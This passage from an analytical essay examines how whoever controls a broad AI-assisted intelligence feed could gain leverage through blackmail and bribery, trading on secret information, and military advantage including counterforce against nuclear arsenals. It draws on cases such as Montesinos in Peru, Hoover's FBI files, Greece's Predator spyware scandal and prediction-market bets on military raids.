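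Politicians were cheap to bribe because Montesinos could choose among them. After the 2000 election, Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change sides and five more to stay in their parties as informants, so he needed only 17 of the 69 members outside Fujimori's party. He could also choose among judges, since three of the five on the Supreme Court could decide a case. By 1997 the government could dismiss 73% of the country's judges because they held only provisional posts.

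Television was different because a single independent channel could do Montesinos serious harm, so he had to buy every widely watched one, and each owner could hold out for more money. McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the check he feared most. Citizens can restrain a government only if they act together, and each will act only if they expect others to. A broadcast tells people about an abuse and lets them know that everyone else has heard about it too.

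They express this with a value V(M, J), where M is 1 if Montesinos controls the media and 0 if he doesn't, and J does the same for the judges:

V(0, 1) = 0 < V(1, 0) < V(1, 1)

He gains something by controlling only the media and more by also controlling the judges, but he gains nothing by controlling only the judges.

McMillan and Zoido accept that television owners received larger bribes partly because they were richer, but point out that the channels were deep in debt, which should have made their owners easier to buy. The size of a bribe also reflects the recipient's bargaining power, so paying someone a hundred times more doesn't mean Montesinos feared them that much more. The time he spent on television is better evidence of how much it mattered to him. He told associates that he met the owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news.

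Montesinos's treatment of Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, supports the same conclusion. In 1997 the channel reported on torture inside the intelligence service and on Montesinos's unexplained income. The government stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship. Only citizens could own a television channel, so a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe. The law was useful to Montesinos, but using it this way provoked protests in Lima and a condemnation from the US House of Representatives.

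Montesinos left one cable channel, Channel N, alone. It had only tens of thousands of viewers and belonged to *El Comercio*, a newspaper whose owners may have valued their reputation too much to sell it. At a press conference on 14 September 2000, an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played a videotape of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, to change sides for $15,000 a month. Nobody knows how the tape left Montesinos's office.

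Channel N showed the tape over and over. Montesinos warned the other owners, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you", but they began to broadcast it too. McMillan and Zoido suggest that too many people already knew about the tape for the owners to ignore it. In the coercion condition, q had risen close to p, because one station's silence could no longer save the network or protect its owner's secrets. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. Police arrested Montesinos in Venezuela, and more than 1,400 Peruvians faced criminal charges.

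A network of 1,400 people is very hard to keep secret. If each member independently had a one in a thousand chance of exposing it, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one of them would.

### Hoover's files

J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI from 1924 until his death in 1972, gained influence over politicians with far fewer explicit deals. The main public record is the Church Committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information*, part of its 1976 Senate report on the intelligence agencies. The FBI routinely searched its files for information on every newly elected governor and member of Congress, and its field offices sent in anything else they had. Headquarters kept summaries to use in its dealings with Congress. The official in charge said this work included "selling" hostile members on "liking the FBI".

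Many members of Congress believed that the FBI held damaging information on each of them. Representative Andrew Young testified that new members heard at orientation that seven agencies kept files on their private lives. Hale Boggs, the House majority leader, said in 1971 that fear of surveillance could compromise a politician's freedom as effectively as surveillance itself.

The coercion condition explains why merely believing that a file exists can be enough to silence an official. A congressman who thinks the FBI has a file on him will put p above zero before anyone threatens him, and may decide that criticising the bureau isn't worth the risk. Since nobody has threatened him, he has nothing to report or record. This may be one reason why Hoover lasted 48 years and Montesinos about ten. The effect is also almost impossible to measure, because a congressman who kept quiet out of fear looks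 just like one who had nothing to say.

The files often contained little. During the 1964 election campaign, President Johnson's staff asked for checks on people who worked for his opponent, Senator Barry Goldwater. According to Time magazine, the FBI checked 15 of them and found damaging information on two, consisting of a traffic violation and a love affair. These checks searched only old files, so they could repeat an allegation that nobody had verified.

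Journalists were targets as well. Johnson's White House requested checks on reporters such as David Brinkley of NBC and Peter Arnett of the Associated Press. When another reporter criticised the FBI, an FBI official told other journalists damaging personal information about him.

The FBI also told presidents what their rivals were planning. In 1961 and 1962, wiretaps on people lobbying over sugar imports revealed which members of a House committee were hostile and which might change their minds. The FBI itself judged that the taps contributed heavily to the passage of the administration's bill. At the 1964 Democratic convention, agents reported which governors the civil rights leader Martin Luther King and his allies hoped would put pressure on Johnson. Hoover told President Nixon's staff that Clark Clifford, a former defence secretary, was going to write an article against the Vietnam War,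 and an aide wrote that they could counteract it "in any number of ways". The coercion condition doesn't apply to these cases, because nobody demanded anything of the victims. A few days' notice can be enough to win over a wavering member or prepare a rebuttal, and the losing side may never find out that this is why it lost.

Hoover offered such material to presidents of both parties, often without being asked. The Church Committee concluded that this entrenched the FBI's position whoever was in power. The people he served could also come to fear him. According to Time, Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman testified that a Justice Department official who held some sensitive FBI records believed Hoover's agents were watching him and would eventually break in to take the records back.

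After Hoover died, his secretary and a colleague went through his personal files and destroyed them. The secretary testified that they had found no official documents, a claim nobody can now check. The Church Committee found that many illegal or abusive domestic intelligence operations had ended only when Congress or the press exposed them or threatened to.

### Predator in Greece

Spyware gives an intruder the contents of a target's phone, including encrypted messages. Dnews' *Greece convicts spyware figures in ‘Predatorgate’ scandal* traces the Greek case to March 2022, when the journalist Thanasis Koukakis revealed that Predator spyware had infected his phone and that the National Intelligence Service had also wiretapped him. Months later, Nikos Androulakis, the leader of the opposition party PASOK, announced that someone had targeted his phone with Predator. The prosecutor eventually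 counted at least 87 identifiable victims, according to Dnews' *Athens Court Hands First Convictions in Greece’s Predator Spyware Scandal*.

On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people linked to Intellexa, the company behind the Predator spyware, and to a firm that allegedly procured it. The court sentenced each to 126 years and eight months, of which they can serve at most eight years under Greek law, and suspended the sentences pending appeal. It also sent the file back to prosecutors to consider espionage charges and the role of other people.

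Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) welcomes the ruling but objects that the prosecution left out whoever ordered the surveillance. Supreme Court prosecutors had cleared government agencies and officials in 2024, despite evidence of their involvement, including findings by the European Parliament. The Greek state denies that it bought or used Predator. After the verdict, a government spokesman said the ruling concerned private individuals, according to reporter.gr's *Σκάνδαλο υποκλοπών*.

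Androulakis says the purpose of the surveillance was to stop him becoming party leader, but he won the leadership anyway. The four convictions were for breaking into phones and intercepting communications, and no court has found that anyone used the material for blackmail. Boggs described the clearest effect on the press. Human Rights Watch found that the threat of surveillance had created an environment of fear among Greek journalists.

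Journalists covering the story have also had to defend themselves in court. Grigoris Dimitriadis, the prime minister's nephew and a former senior aide, sued one of them twice and lost the second case in July 2026, according to *Court rejects former prime ministerial aide’s second SLAPP against Predatorgate journalist* (Simits, 2026). Eight alleged targets are suing over Predator for €7.6 million, and a court will hear their case in April 2027, according to *Predator* (Ντάφλος, 2026). Many of the other victims may not want years of litigation, but some may also fear that a trial would reveal what was on their phones. An outsider can't tell which of these reasons kept a victim from suing.

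### What AI changes

The main change is that AI reduces the work of finding and keeping compromising material. Hoover's staff at the FBI wrote a summary on somebody when that person won an election. Whoever controls a modern intelligence feed could keep a summary on every law student and trainee reporter, in case one of them became important twenty years later. They could also search for things the FBI's index never recorded, such as an official's expense claim for a hotel on a night when the official's phone was at home.

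Bribes would also be easier to price and monitor. Montesinos said it took him about three weeks to agree terms with one congresswoman, who ended up with $50,000 a month, far more than most. With her bank records and private messages, he might have known how little she would accept. He also paid people to transcribe television news around the clock so he could check whether the stations' owners were keeping their side of the deal. Software can now do that transcribing and checking, and it can compare a judge's rulings or a newspaper's coverage before and after a payment.

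A smaller staff would also mean fewer potential leakers. Montesinos's bookkeeper later described his finances, and somebody took the Kouri tape from his office. Automation could replace many such people, but each target would still learn about the scheme when the holder made a threat or an offer, and could go to a journalist or the police.

That risk limits how far the holder can go. Suppose a threat has a 60% chance of gaining the holder 10, but the holder would lose 200 if it were discovered. The expected gain is 6, so the threat isn't worth making if there is more than a 3% chance that the target will report it and be believed. If the holder already controls the press and the prosecutors, it might lose only 20 and could accept a risk of up to 30%. This helps explain why Montesinos spent so much on television. It also means cheap analysis is most dangerous where the press and courts are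 already weak.

AI doesn't solve the credibility problem either. The judge still has to believe that the holder will publish if she refuses and keep quiet if she complies. Digital records may even make a promise of silence harder to believe, because the holder can't prove that it has deleted every copy.

### Forgery and denial

Kouri claimed on television that the $15,000 was a personal loan from the secret-police chief. Today he might say that AI had made the tape. If many people believed such denials, exposure would do less damage and blackmail would be less effective. For example, if a plausible denial halved the judge's loss from 100 to 50, the holder's threat would work only if she thought exposure was more than 40% likely, up from 20%.

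Besides compromising videos, a feed may have records of bank transfers and phone locations, which a target can't easily dismiss as fakes when banks and phone companies have their own copies. Public doubt about videos also does little to protect a judge who fears her husband's reaction to evidence of an affair, because he can compare a video with the nights he knows she was away.

A holder of the feed that finds nothing damaging about an honest official could still blackmail them with forged evidence, using true details from the feed to make it convincing. The threat would be weaker than one based on a real secret, but an official facing an election in a week may not have time to disprove the forgery.

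Doubt about recordings could also protect the holder from exposure. The Kouri tape brought down a government partly because people believed it, and Kouri's claim that the money was a loan practically confirmed that the tape was real. A government in the same position now could call the tape a fake and have friendly channels repeat the claim. Easy forgery would probably hurt a whistle-blower with a single recording more than the holder of a feed.

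## Leverage over markets

Someone who learns news before it is public can profit by trading on it. A blackmailer needs the target to give in rather than go to the police, but a trader needs only a willing seller, who usually never learns who bought the shares or why. How much the holder of an intelligence feed could make this way depends on how heavily other people trade and how many of them have the same information.

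### What one informed trader can earn

Economists usually start from the model in Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). In its simplest version, people trade one company's shares once. An insider knows what a share will be worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash. Market makers, the dealers who set the price, see only the total of all orders, so they can't tell the insider's order from the rest.

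Let v be the true value of a share. Before trading, it has an average of p₀ and a standard deviation (a measure of how far it typically strays from the average) of σᵥ. The noise traders' combined order, u, has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σᵤ. The insider sees v but not u, and orders x shares. The market makers see x + u and set the price p at their best estimate of v. If v and u follow normal distributions, the insider and the market makers settle on these rules:

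x = (σᵤ/σᵥ)(v − p₀)

p = p₀ + λ(x + u), where λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ)

Here λ is the amount by which each extra share ordered moves the price. The insider expects to make v − p₀ − λx on each share. A bigger order means more shares but also a worse price for all of them, so the insider does best by stopping when its order has pushed the price halfway to the true value. Averaged over all the values v might take, this gives

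expected profit = ½σᵥσᵤ

Suppose σᵥ is $2 a share and σᵤ is one million shares. The insider then expects to make $1 million a round. If it learns that a share is worth $2 more than people think, it buys a million shares, which pushes the price up by $1 and leaves a profit of $1 a share.

The trade also moves the price, which reveals half of what the insider knew, in the sense that the market makers' uncertainty, measured by the variance of v, falls by half. An insider that can spread its orders over many small trades earns twice as much, $2 million in this example, but by the end the price reveals everything it knew.

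Noise traders' orders hide the insider's, and their losses are the insider's profit, because the market makers break even on average. If noise trading doubles, so does the insider's profit. A holder that knows everything about a company will still make very little from its shares if hardly anyone else trades them.

### Why exclusivity matters

If n traders all know v and act separately, their combined expected profit is

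σᵥσᵤ × √n/(n + 1)

The table uses the same share as before.

| Informed traders | Combined profit | Profit for each | Share of the secret that the price reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 50% |
| 2 | $943,000 | $471,000 | 67% |
| 10 | $575,000 | $57,500 | 91% |
| 100 | $198,000 | $1,980 | 99% |

A single insider limits its buying because each purchase raises the price it pays. When there are ten insiders, each one's buying mostly raises the price for the other nine, so together they buy far more and the price moves most of the way to the true value.

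A single rival cuts the original insider's profit by more than half. Two clients trading on the same secret would make $943,000 between them, less than a holder of the information could make alone, so the holder would do better to trade for itself or sell to only one client in each market.

Competition can't remove the advantage entirely, for a reason Grossman and Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected all information, nobody could recover the cost of gathering it, so people would stop, and prices would have nothing to reflect. Instead, traders pay for information until the expected gain only just covers the cost. This requires some randomness to hide what they know. In Pennacchi's model in *Asset Pricing with Differential Information*, that randomness comes from unpredictable shifts in the supply of shares.

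The cost of information therefore affects how many rivals a holder will have. In the example above, only one trader can profit from becoming informed if it costs $500,000 a round, but eleven can if it costs $50,000. AI that makes analysis cheaper should bring in more competitors, provided they can get the same data. A holder that is merely quick at reading public documents should expect rivals, but one that reads a finance minister's messages may have none.

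### Coup plans, press releases and car parks

Some of the best evidence that state secrets reach markets comes from the Cold War. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) uses declassified CIA documents to date 22 secret decisions about overthrowing the governments of Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. American officials made most of these decisions, and British and Belgian officials made some. Most approved or advanced a coup, and a few called one off. All five governments had seized property from foreign companies, which could hope to get it back after a coup. The paper measures how those companies' share prices moved after each decision, adjusting for movements in the wider market.

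The researchers estimate that a company that had lost all its assets would have gained 9.4% in the four days starting with an authorisation. The average company in the study had lost property worth about 18% of its market value, which implies a gain of about 1.6%. Returns were in the top tenth of their usual range after eight of the 22 decisions, compared with about two expected by chance. The effect disappeared when the researchers moved the dates forwards or backwards by 5 to 40 days. It grew when they excluded days when the *New York Times* had mentioned the country and its leader.

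The effect was clear in Congo, Guatemala and Iran, small in Chile and absent in Cuba. Traders may have already expected an authorisation against Cuba because American hostility was so public, or they may have expected the invasion to fail. Dube and colleagues couldn't identify who was trading, but the plans could have leaked in many ways. For example, Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA for much of the period, had been a director of United Fruit, whose land Guatemala had seized. In total, the secret authorisations raised share prices about three times as much as the coups did, so anyone who waited for public news missed most of the gain.

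In a later case, between 2010 and 2015, hackers in Ukraine broke into Business Wire, Marketwired and PR Newswire, which distribute companies' announcements. They sold traders early access to press releases, often only a few hours before publication. US prosecutors said the group stole about 150,000 releases and made about $30 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, sued a larger group of traders and put the profits at more than $100 million.

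Satellite data can give investors a legal information advantage. *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona and colleagues, 2025) studied satellite counts of cars in the car parks of about 67,000 shops belonging to 44 US retailers. A fuller car park usually meant better sales. An investor who bought shares in retailers with busier car parks and bet against those with emptier ones would have earned between 4% and 5% in the three days around the companies' quarterly results. Some hedge funds were already buying these counts, yet share prices reflected them poorly until the results came out. Most people couldn't afford the data, and small investors tended to be on the losing side of the trades.

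### Bets on military operations

Someone who wanted to profit from knowing about a planned raid used to have to work out which share prices it would move. Prediction markets have made profiting easier, because they sell contracts that pay $1 if a particular event happens and nothing if it doesn't.

Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an American special forces sergeant, helped plan the operation in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, he opened an account on the prediction market Polymarket on 26 December, staked about $33,034 on roughly 13 bets and made $409,881. He faces five counts, including wire fraud and breaches of commodities law. The case was the first in which the US commodities regulator brought insider-trading charges over contracts of this kind, according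 to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026).

Van Dyke pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 7 December. The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says* reports that prosecutors expect him to argue that such trading was common among soldiers. In October the judge refused to dismiss the charges. She ruled that military plans can count as property under fraud law, but left for trial the question of whether commodities law covers bets on geopolitical events, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026).

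Israeli prosecutors have brought a similar case. Ynet's *An Air Force major knew about the date of the attack* says a reserve officer allegedly sent a friend the date of Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran over WhatsApp. The friend bet on it and won $162,663, which the two agreed to split. They allegedly made about $5,000 betting on a strike in Yemen that September, and the friend bet on another attack on Iran in January 2026. The friend had also told five acquaintances about the June attack, so the leak reached at least six people.

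In August, US authorities were preparing charges against another service member suspected of making more than $1 million from bets on Iran and Venezuela, according to NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Israel has arrested another air force officer over bets on Iran and Yemen, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen*.

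In *Prediction Market Odds*, Frances reports a wider study by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, of bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced at less than a 35% chance. Across Polymarket, 14% of these bets won, compared with 52% in markets on military and defence events. A group of 152 accounts won more than $8 million in total and succeeded on over 97% of their riskiest bets. Some of these bettors may have been lucky, or good at reading flight-tracking data, but a gap that large is hard to explain without some leaks.

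Prosecutors haven't alleged that any of the accused used AI or had access to anything like a feed. Each apparently had one secret, which he learned at work. A feed's holder would have many more secrets but would face the same obstacles in trading on them.

### What limits the gains

Market depth, the amount of trading it takes to move a price, limits how much even a holder that nobody suspects can make. The 152 successful Polymarket accounts made only about $53,000 each. In larger markets the holder could spread its trades across many shares, and with separate news about 1,000 shares like the one in the example, it would expect to make $1 billion a round. But few shares trade that heavily, and on most days there is no important secret about most companies.

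Medallion, a fund run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, gives a better idea of how much the holder of such a feed could earn by trading. The fund looks for statistical patterns in many markets. Zuckerman, in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), estimates that it made more than $100 billion in trading profits over three decades. Its managers kept the fund to about $10 billion because bigger trades would have moved prices against them. The holder of a feed full of secrets might earn more, but would face the same limit. A few billion dollars a year would make the holder very rich, though still much poorer than a large state.

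Prices can also reveal what a trader knows. Akey, Grégoire and Martineau found in *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (2022) that trading by the newswire hackers' customers moved an extra 15% of the news about company earnings into prices before publication. Dealers responded by charging more to trade. Informed trading is easier to see on Polymarket, because every trade is on a public ledger. Larger accounts and automated services appeared to copy the 152 winners. Foreign intelligence services can watch too, as the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warned in October when he banned troops from betting on non-public information. He said people who bet on military outcomes "create a signal" (*New Pentagon directive bans troops from using nonpublic info to bet*, Boston 25 News).

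A patient holder could reduce this problem but not remove it. *Kyle Meets Friedman*, a 2025 paper, examines an investor who receives a new private signal in every period and has to disclose its trades afterwards. The investor does best by using some of its knowledge now and disguising the rest for later, much as a household saves part of its income. A holder with a constant supply of secrets could do the same, but it couldn't save a secret about tomorrow's announcement for long.

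Market surveillance works best against people like Van Dyke, whose account was only days old and bet entirely on Venezuela. Polymarket says it spotted the trading and alerted the Justice Department (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. soldier charged with using classified intel to win $400K Polymarket bet*, 2026). The company has referred dozens of its traders to the department (Tupikova, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, 2026). By contrast, the newswire scheme spread its trades across many accounts and lasted about five years.

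The threat of punishment may also make trades smaller without stopping them. Carre et al. (2021) add to Kyle's model a penalty that grows with the size of the insider's order, which gives the insider a reason to order fewer shares. The penalty can represent the expected cost of prosecution. That cost would matter a great deal to a dozen employees who secretly used their agency's feed and could go to prison for it, but much less to a state that traded through a friendly fund abroad, or to a company that had gathered its data lawfully and broken no duty by trading on it.

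Where the data is for sale, rival funds with similar tools are the most effective limit. In the earlier example, ten equally informed funds would make $57,500 each, and a hundredth would struggle to cover its running costs. But where the data is secret, rivals without access to it would be less informed than the holder even with excellent software, and some of them would sell assets to the holder.

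### Borrowers, bidders and regulators

A holder could avoid several of these limits by using its knowledge in a private negotiation, where no market makers are watching its orders. Suppose a government must borrow $10 billion by Friday. It hopes to pay 6% interest but would accept 7%, because otherwise it couldn't pay its soldiers. A lender that knows this can hold out for 7% and collect an extra $100 million a year. The tactic fails if another lender offers 6.1%, so it works best on governments with few other lenders.

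The nearest documented case is a cartel in which bank traders used chat rooms to exchange information about prices and volumes, including before government bond auctions. In 2021 the European Commission fined Nomura, UBS and UniCredit a total of €371 million over it. The traders learned about competing bids, but there is no public evidence that they knew the most a government would pay.

Knowing a bidder's limit is just as valuable. If one company would pay $1 billion for a mine and the next would stop at $900 million, a seller who knows both limits can ask for $999 million instead of settling for a little over $900 million. A rival who knows a sealed bid can beat it by a dollar. The *Baltimore Sun* reported in 1995 that the NSA had intercepted calls and faxes between the aircraft maker Airbus, Saudi Arabia's national airline and the Saudi government. The agency reportedly learned that Airbus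 agents were offering bribes and told US officials, who were backing a rival American bid. Boeing and McDonnell Douglas won the $6 billion contract. The report is evidence that a state has used interception to influence a commercial contest, though nobody has shown that the American companies saw Airbus's prices.

People have also traded on regulators' plans. In United States v. Blaszczak, a consultant passed a hedge fund unpublished details of what Medicare, the US health programme for older people, would pay for certain treatments. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that this information was not "property" under the fraud laws because it was regulatory, as Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) explains. The judge in Van Dyke's case distinguished military plans from such information, reasoning that the plans have value to the military itself. Some charges that apply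 to a soldier's bet may therefore not apply to a trade on a health regulator's next decision.

There is no public case of anyone using a broad feed to find a government's borrowing limit, or collecting bidders' limits and regulators' plans across many industries. Both scenarios are conjecture, though each would require only information that some agency or company already has.

### When money becomes power

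Bribing a state can be cheap compared with trading profits. In Peru, Montesinos's regular payments to politicians, judges and television owners came to roughly $3.5 million a month, which four successful rounds in Kyle's example would have covered. A holder with money still needs people who will take it and keep quiet, so trading profits are more useful to one who already has leverage over officials.

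Investors with enough money can also force a government to abandon a policy that was already weak. In September 1992 George Soros's fund, like many others, bet that Britain could not keep its currency within the limits of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism. The fund sold about $10 billion worth of pounds. The Bank of England spent heavily and raised interest rates, but Britain left the mechanism within a day, and the fund made about $1 billion. Soros didn't need secret information, but someone who knew how much the Treasury was prepared to spend before giving up could have made the same bet with far less risk.

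A holder could sometimes have great power over a company without making much money from trading its shares. In January 2023 Hindenburg Research, a small American firm that bets against companies and publishes allegations about them, accused India's Adani Group of fraud and share manipulation. Adani denied it, but its companies lost more than $100 billion in market value within weeks. Hindenburg later said it had earned only about $4 million from the bet. A holder that knew of real fraud could threaten to reveal it unless the company sold it a port or dropped a lawsuit, and that threat could be worth far more than a bet against the shares. Like a blackmailed judge, the company would doubt whether the holder would keep its promise to stay silent.

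Trading also gives the holder a reason to influence events. Hegseth made this point about an analyst who has money on an outcome, and Dube and colleagues argue that the share-price gains gave companies a strong incentive to lobby for coups, although they couldn't show that this changed US policy. A holder with leverage over an energy minister could bet on a pipeline delay without having to forecast her decision, then have her delay the pipeline and use some of the profit to pay the next official.

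## Leverage over militaries and rival states

Unlike a blackmailed judge or a cheated investor, a state has no police to turn to when a rival takes something from it, so what it can demand of the rival depends largely on what would happen if they fought. The holder of a feed could learn how much a rival would concede to avoid a war, where it keeps its weapons, and when it is about to attack. The holder could then demand more, disarm the rival or attack first.

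### Bargaining with a better-informed state

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes fail to. In his model, states A and B divide something they both want, such as territory, and x is the share that goes to A. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs them c_A and c_B, measured in the same units as the prize. A then expects p − c_A from a war and B expects 1 − p − c_B, so both prefer to settle whenever

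p − c_A < x < p + c_B

Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6 and fighting would cause each side losses worth 0.1 of the prize. A expects 0.5 from a war and B expects 0.3, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war, assuming they can divide the prize and neither enjoys gambling. The losses are measured relative to how much each side values the prize, so they are high for a state with little interest in the territory, even if the fighting would do it little damage.

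If A knows B's true limit and can make B choose between accepting its terms and fighting, it can demand 0.7. If A doesn't know the limit, it has to guess. Suppose B's costs are either 0.1 or 0.3, so it would concede at most 0.7 or 0.9, respectively. Demanding 0.9 gets A more if B accepts, but it starts a war if B's limit is 0.7.

| Chance that B would concede 0.9 | A's best demand if it has to guess | Chance of war | A's average result if it guesses | A's average result if it knows |
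|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.9 | 40% | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 40% | 0.7 | 0% | 0.70 | 0.78 |

If B is probably willing to concede 0.9, an uninformed A demands that much and risks a war that better knowledge would prevent. If B probably isn't, an uninformed A demands only 0.7, so there is no war to prevent, and knowledge only lets A take another 0.2 from a B that turns out to be weak. A feed could therefore make peace more likely or only make its terms worse for the rival, depending on how much risk the holder would have taken without it.

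Peace is more reliable when both sides have good information. Suppose state A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a war, while state B thinks its own chance is 60%. If each expects fighting to lose it the equivalent of 10% of what is in dispute, A won't accept less than 70% and B won't concede more than 50%, so they can't agree. If both saw the same evidence, they should reach the same estimate of who would win and could settle.

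States rarely share such evidence, because each gains by seeming stronger or more determined than it is. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. But Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg. If he could have read the Russian government's private messages, he might have known that the warning was serious.

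Good intelligence on one side may not prevent a war, as Fearon's account of Japan and Russia in 1904 illustrates. Japanese intelligence had a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in north-east Asia. Russia's leaders believed Japan would not dare attack and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan couldn't correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims about its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. The holder of a worldwide intelligence feed would have a similar problem, since proving what it knows would often reveal how it found out.

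### Finding and destroying nuclear weapons

A state that would lose every battle can still resist demands if it has a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive an attack. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can put only limited pressure on Russia on issues Russia cares enough about. If the feed's holder could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival launched them (a counterforce attack), it would escape that limit.

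Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is making attacks on nuclear arsenals easier. States have protected their nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, and by concealing them. According to Lieber, large gains in accuracy have made hardening less effective, and a revolution in remote sensing has done the same to concealment. Halving the distance by which a warhead misses a silo is worth about as much as making the explosion eight times as powerful. *AI and ISR*, a forum essay on AI and military surveillance, cites an estimate that a moderately sized group of radar satellites could almost continuously watch most of the areas where mobile missiles are likely to be.

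Suppose a state has N launchers, and an attacker finds a share f of them and destroys a share d of those it finds. The number that survive is

N(1 − fd)

With 100 launchers, the results are as follows. The last column assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'.

| Found | Destroyed, of those found | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|---|
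| 90% | 90% | 19 | less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 97% | about 4 | about 2% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | about 0.2 | about 82% |

Even four launchers may deter an attack, because each could destroy at least one city and missile defences would have to stop every warhead. If each launcher fired one warhead and the defences had an 80% chance of stopping each one, there would still be a 59% chance that at least one got through. If the defences had a 95% chance of stopping each one, that risk would be about 19%, and few leaders would accept a risk that high of losing a city over a border dispute. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes the optimists' view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because even a small probability of nuclear retaliation can outweigh what an attacker hopes to gain.

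But a country left with four launchers might not be as well protected as it was with 100. Its leaders would have to decide whether to fire at an enemy that still had hundreds of warheads and could destroy their remaining cities in return. They might give in instead. If both sides can foresee this, the attacker may gain leverage from being able to disarm its rival, even if it never does so.

An attacker can miss many targets in a state without nuclear weapons and try again the next day. The US military hit more than 13,000 targets in its 2026 war on Iran and used AI to combine intelligence, prioritise targets and plan strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, suits such a campaign, but a first strike against a nuclear-armed state leaves almost no room for error.

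### Why a disarming strike is still so hard

A sighting of a mobile launcher goes out of date quickly. Land-based missiles take up to about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could reach any point within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres, slightly larger than Luxembourg. At 80 kilometres an hour the area grows to about 5,000 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would reduce these areas, and an attacker might track the launcher after firing. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker would have to bombard, because the United States probably has far more satellite images and intercepts than its analysts can examine.

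The defender can respond cheaply by moving launchers at night or under clouds, hiding them in tunnels, covering roads with netting and building decoys. If a state mixed 100 launchers with 400 decoys that looked the same to an attacker, the attacker would need 1,000 warheads to aim two at each. That is nearly two-thirds of the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed each of the United States and Russia before it expired in February 2026.

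Submarines are harder to find than launchers. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are vast and noisy, and modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A search system could combine sonar with magnetic sensors, which respond to a steel hull, and satellite radar, which might pick up a submarine's wake. But the searcher would need huge numbers of sensors, some in waters where its rival could sabotage them. The rival could also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. Missing even one submarine could be disastrous, because it may carry up to 200 warheads.

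Critics have objected most strongly to the claim that missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2019), in *Correspondence*, argue that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to think this was true of American submarines. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. However, from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic.

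An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the missiles. Winter-Levy thinks AI would be most likely to help through hacking, though he says its effect on command networks is also the hardest to assess. But some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, and nuclear states use several separate networks. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

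The attacker also can't properly test its method in advance. To be 95% sure that the method misses fewer than one launcher in a thousand, it would have to check about 3,000 cases without finding a miss, and its rival won't reveal where the launchers really were. Mistakes may also be correlated, as in the earlier false-alarm example, so one good decoy design could fool the system everywhere at once. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who took part in the same interview, asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

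AI may help deception more than it helps detection. War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* argued this in 2019, years before the current models. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (January 2026) describes hiding versus finding as one of the competitions that AI could change, and recommends that armed forces rely more on large numbers and deception.

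### How AI could change the balance

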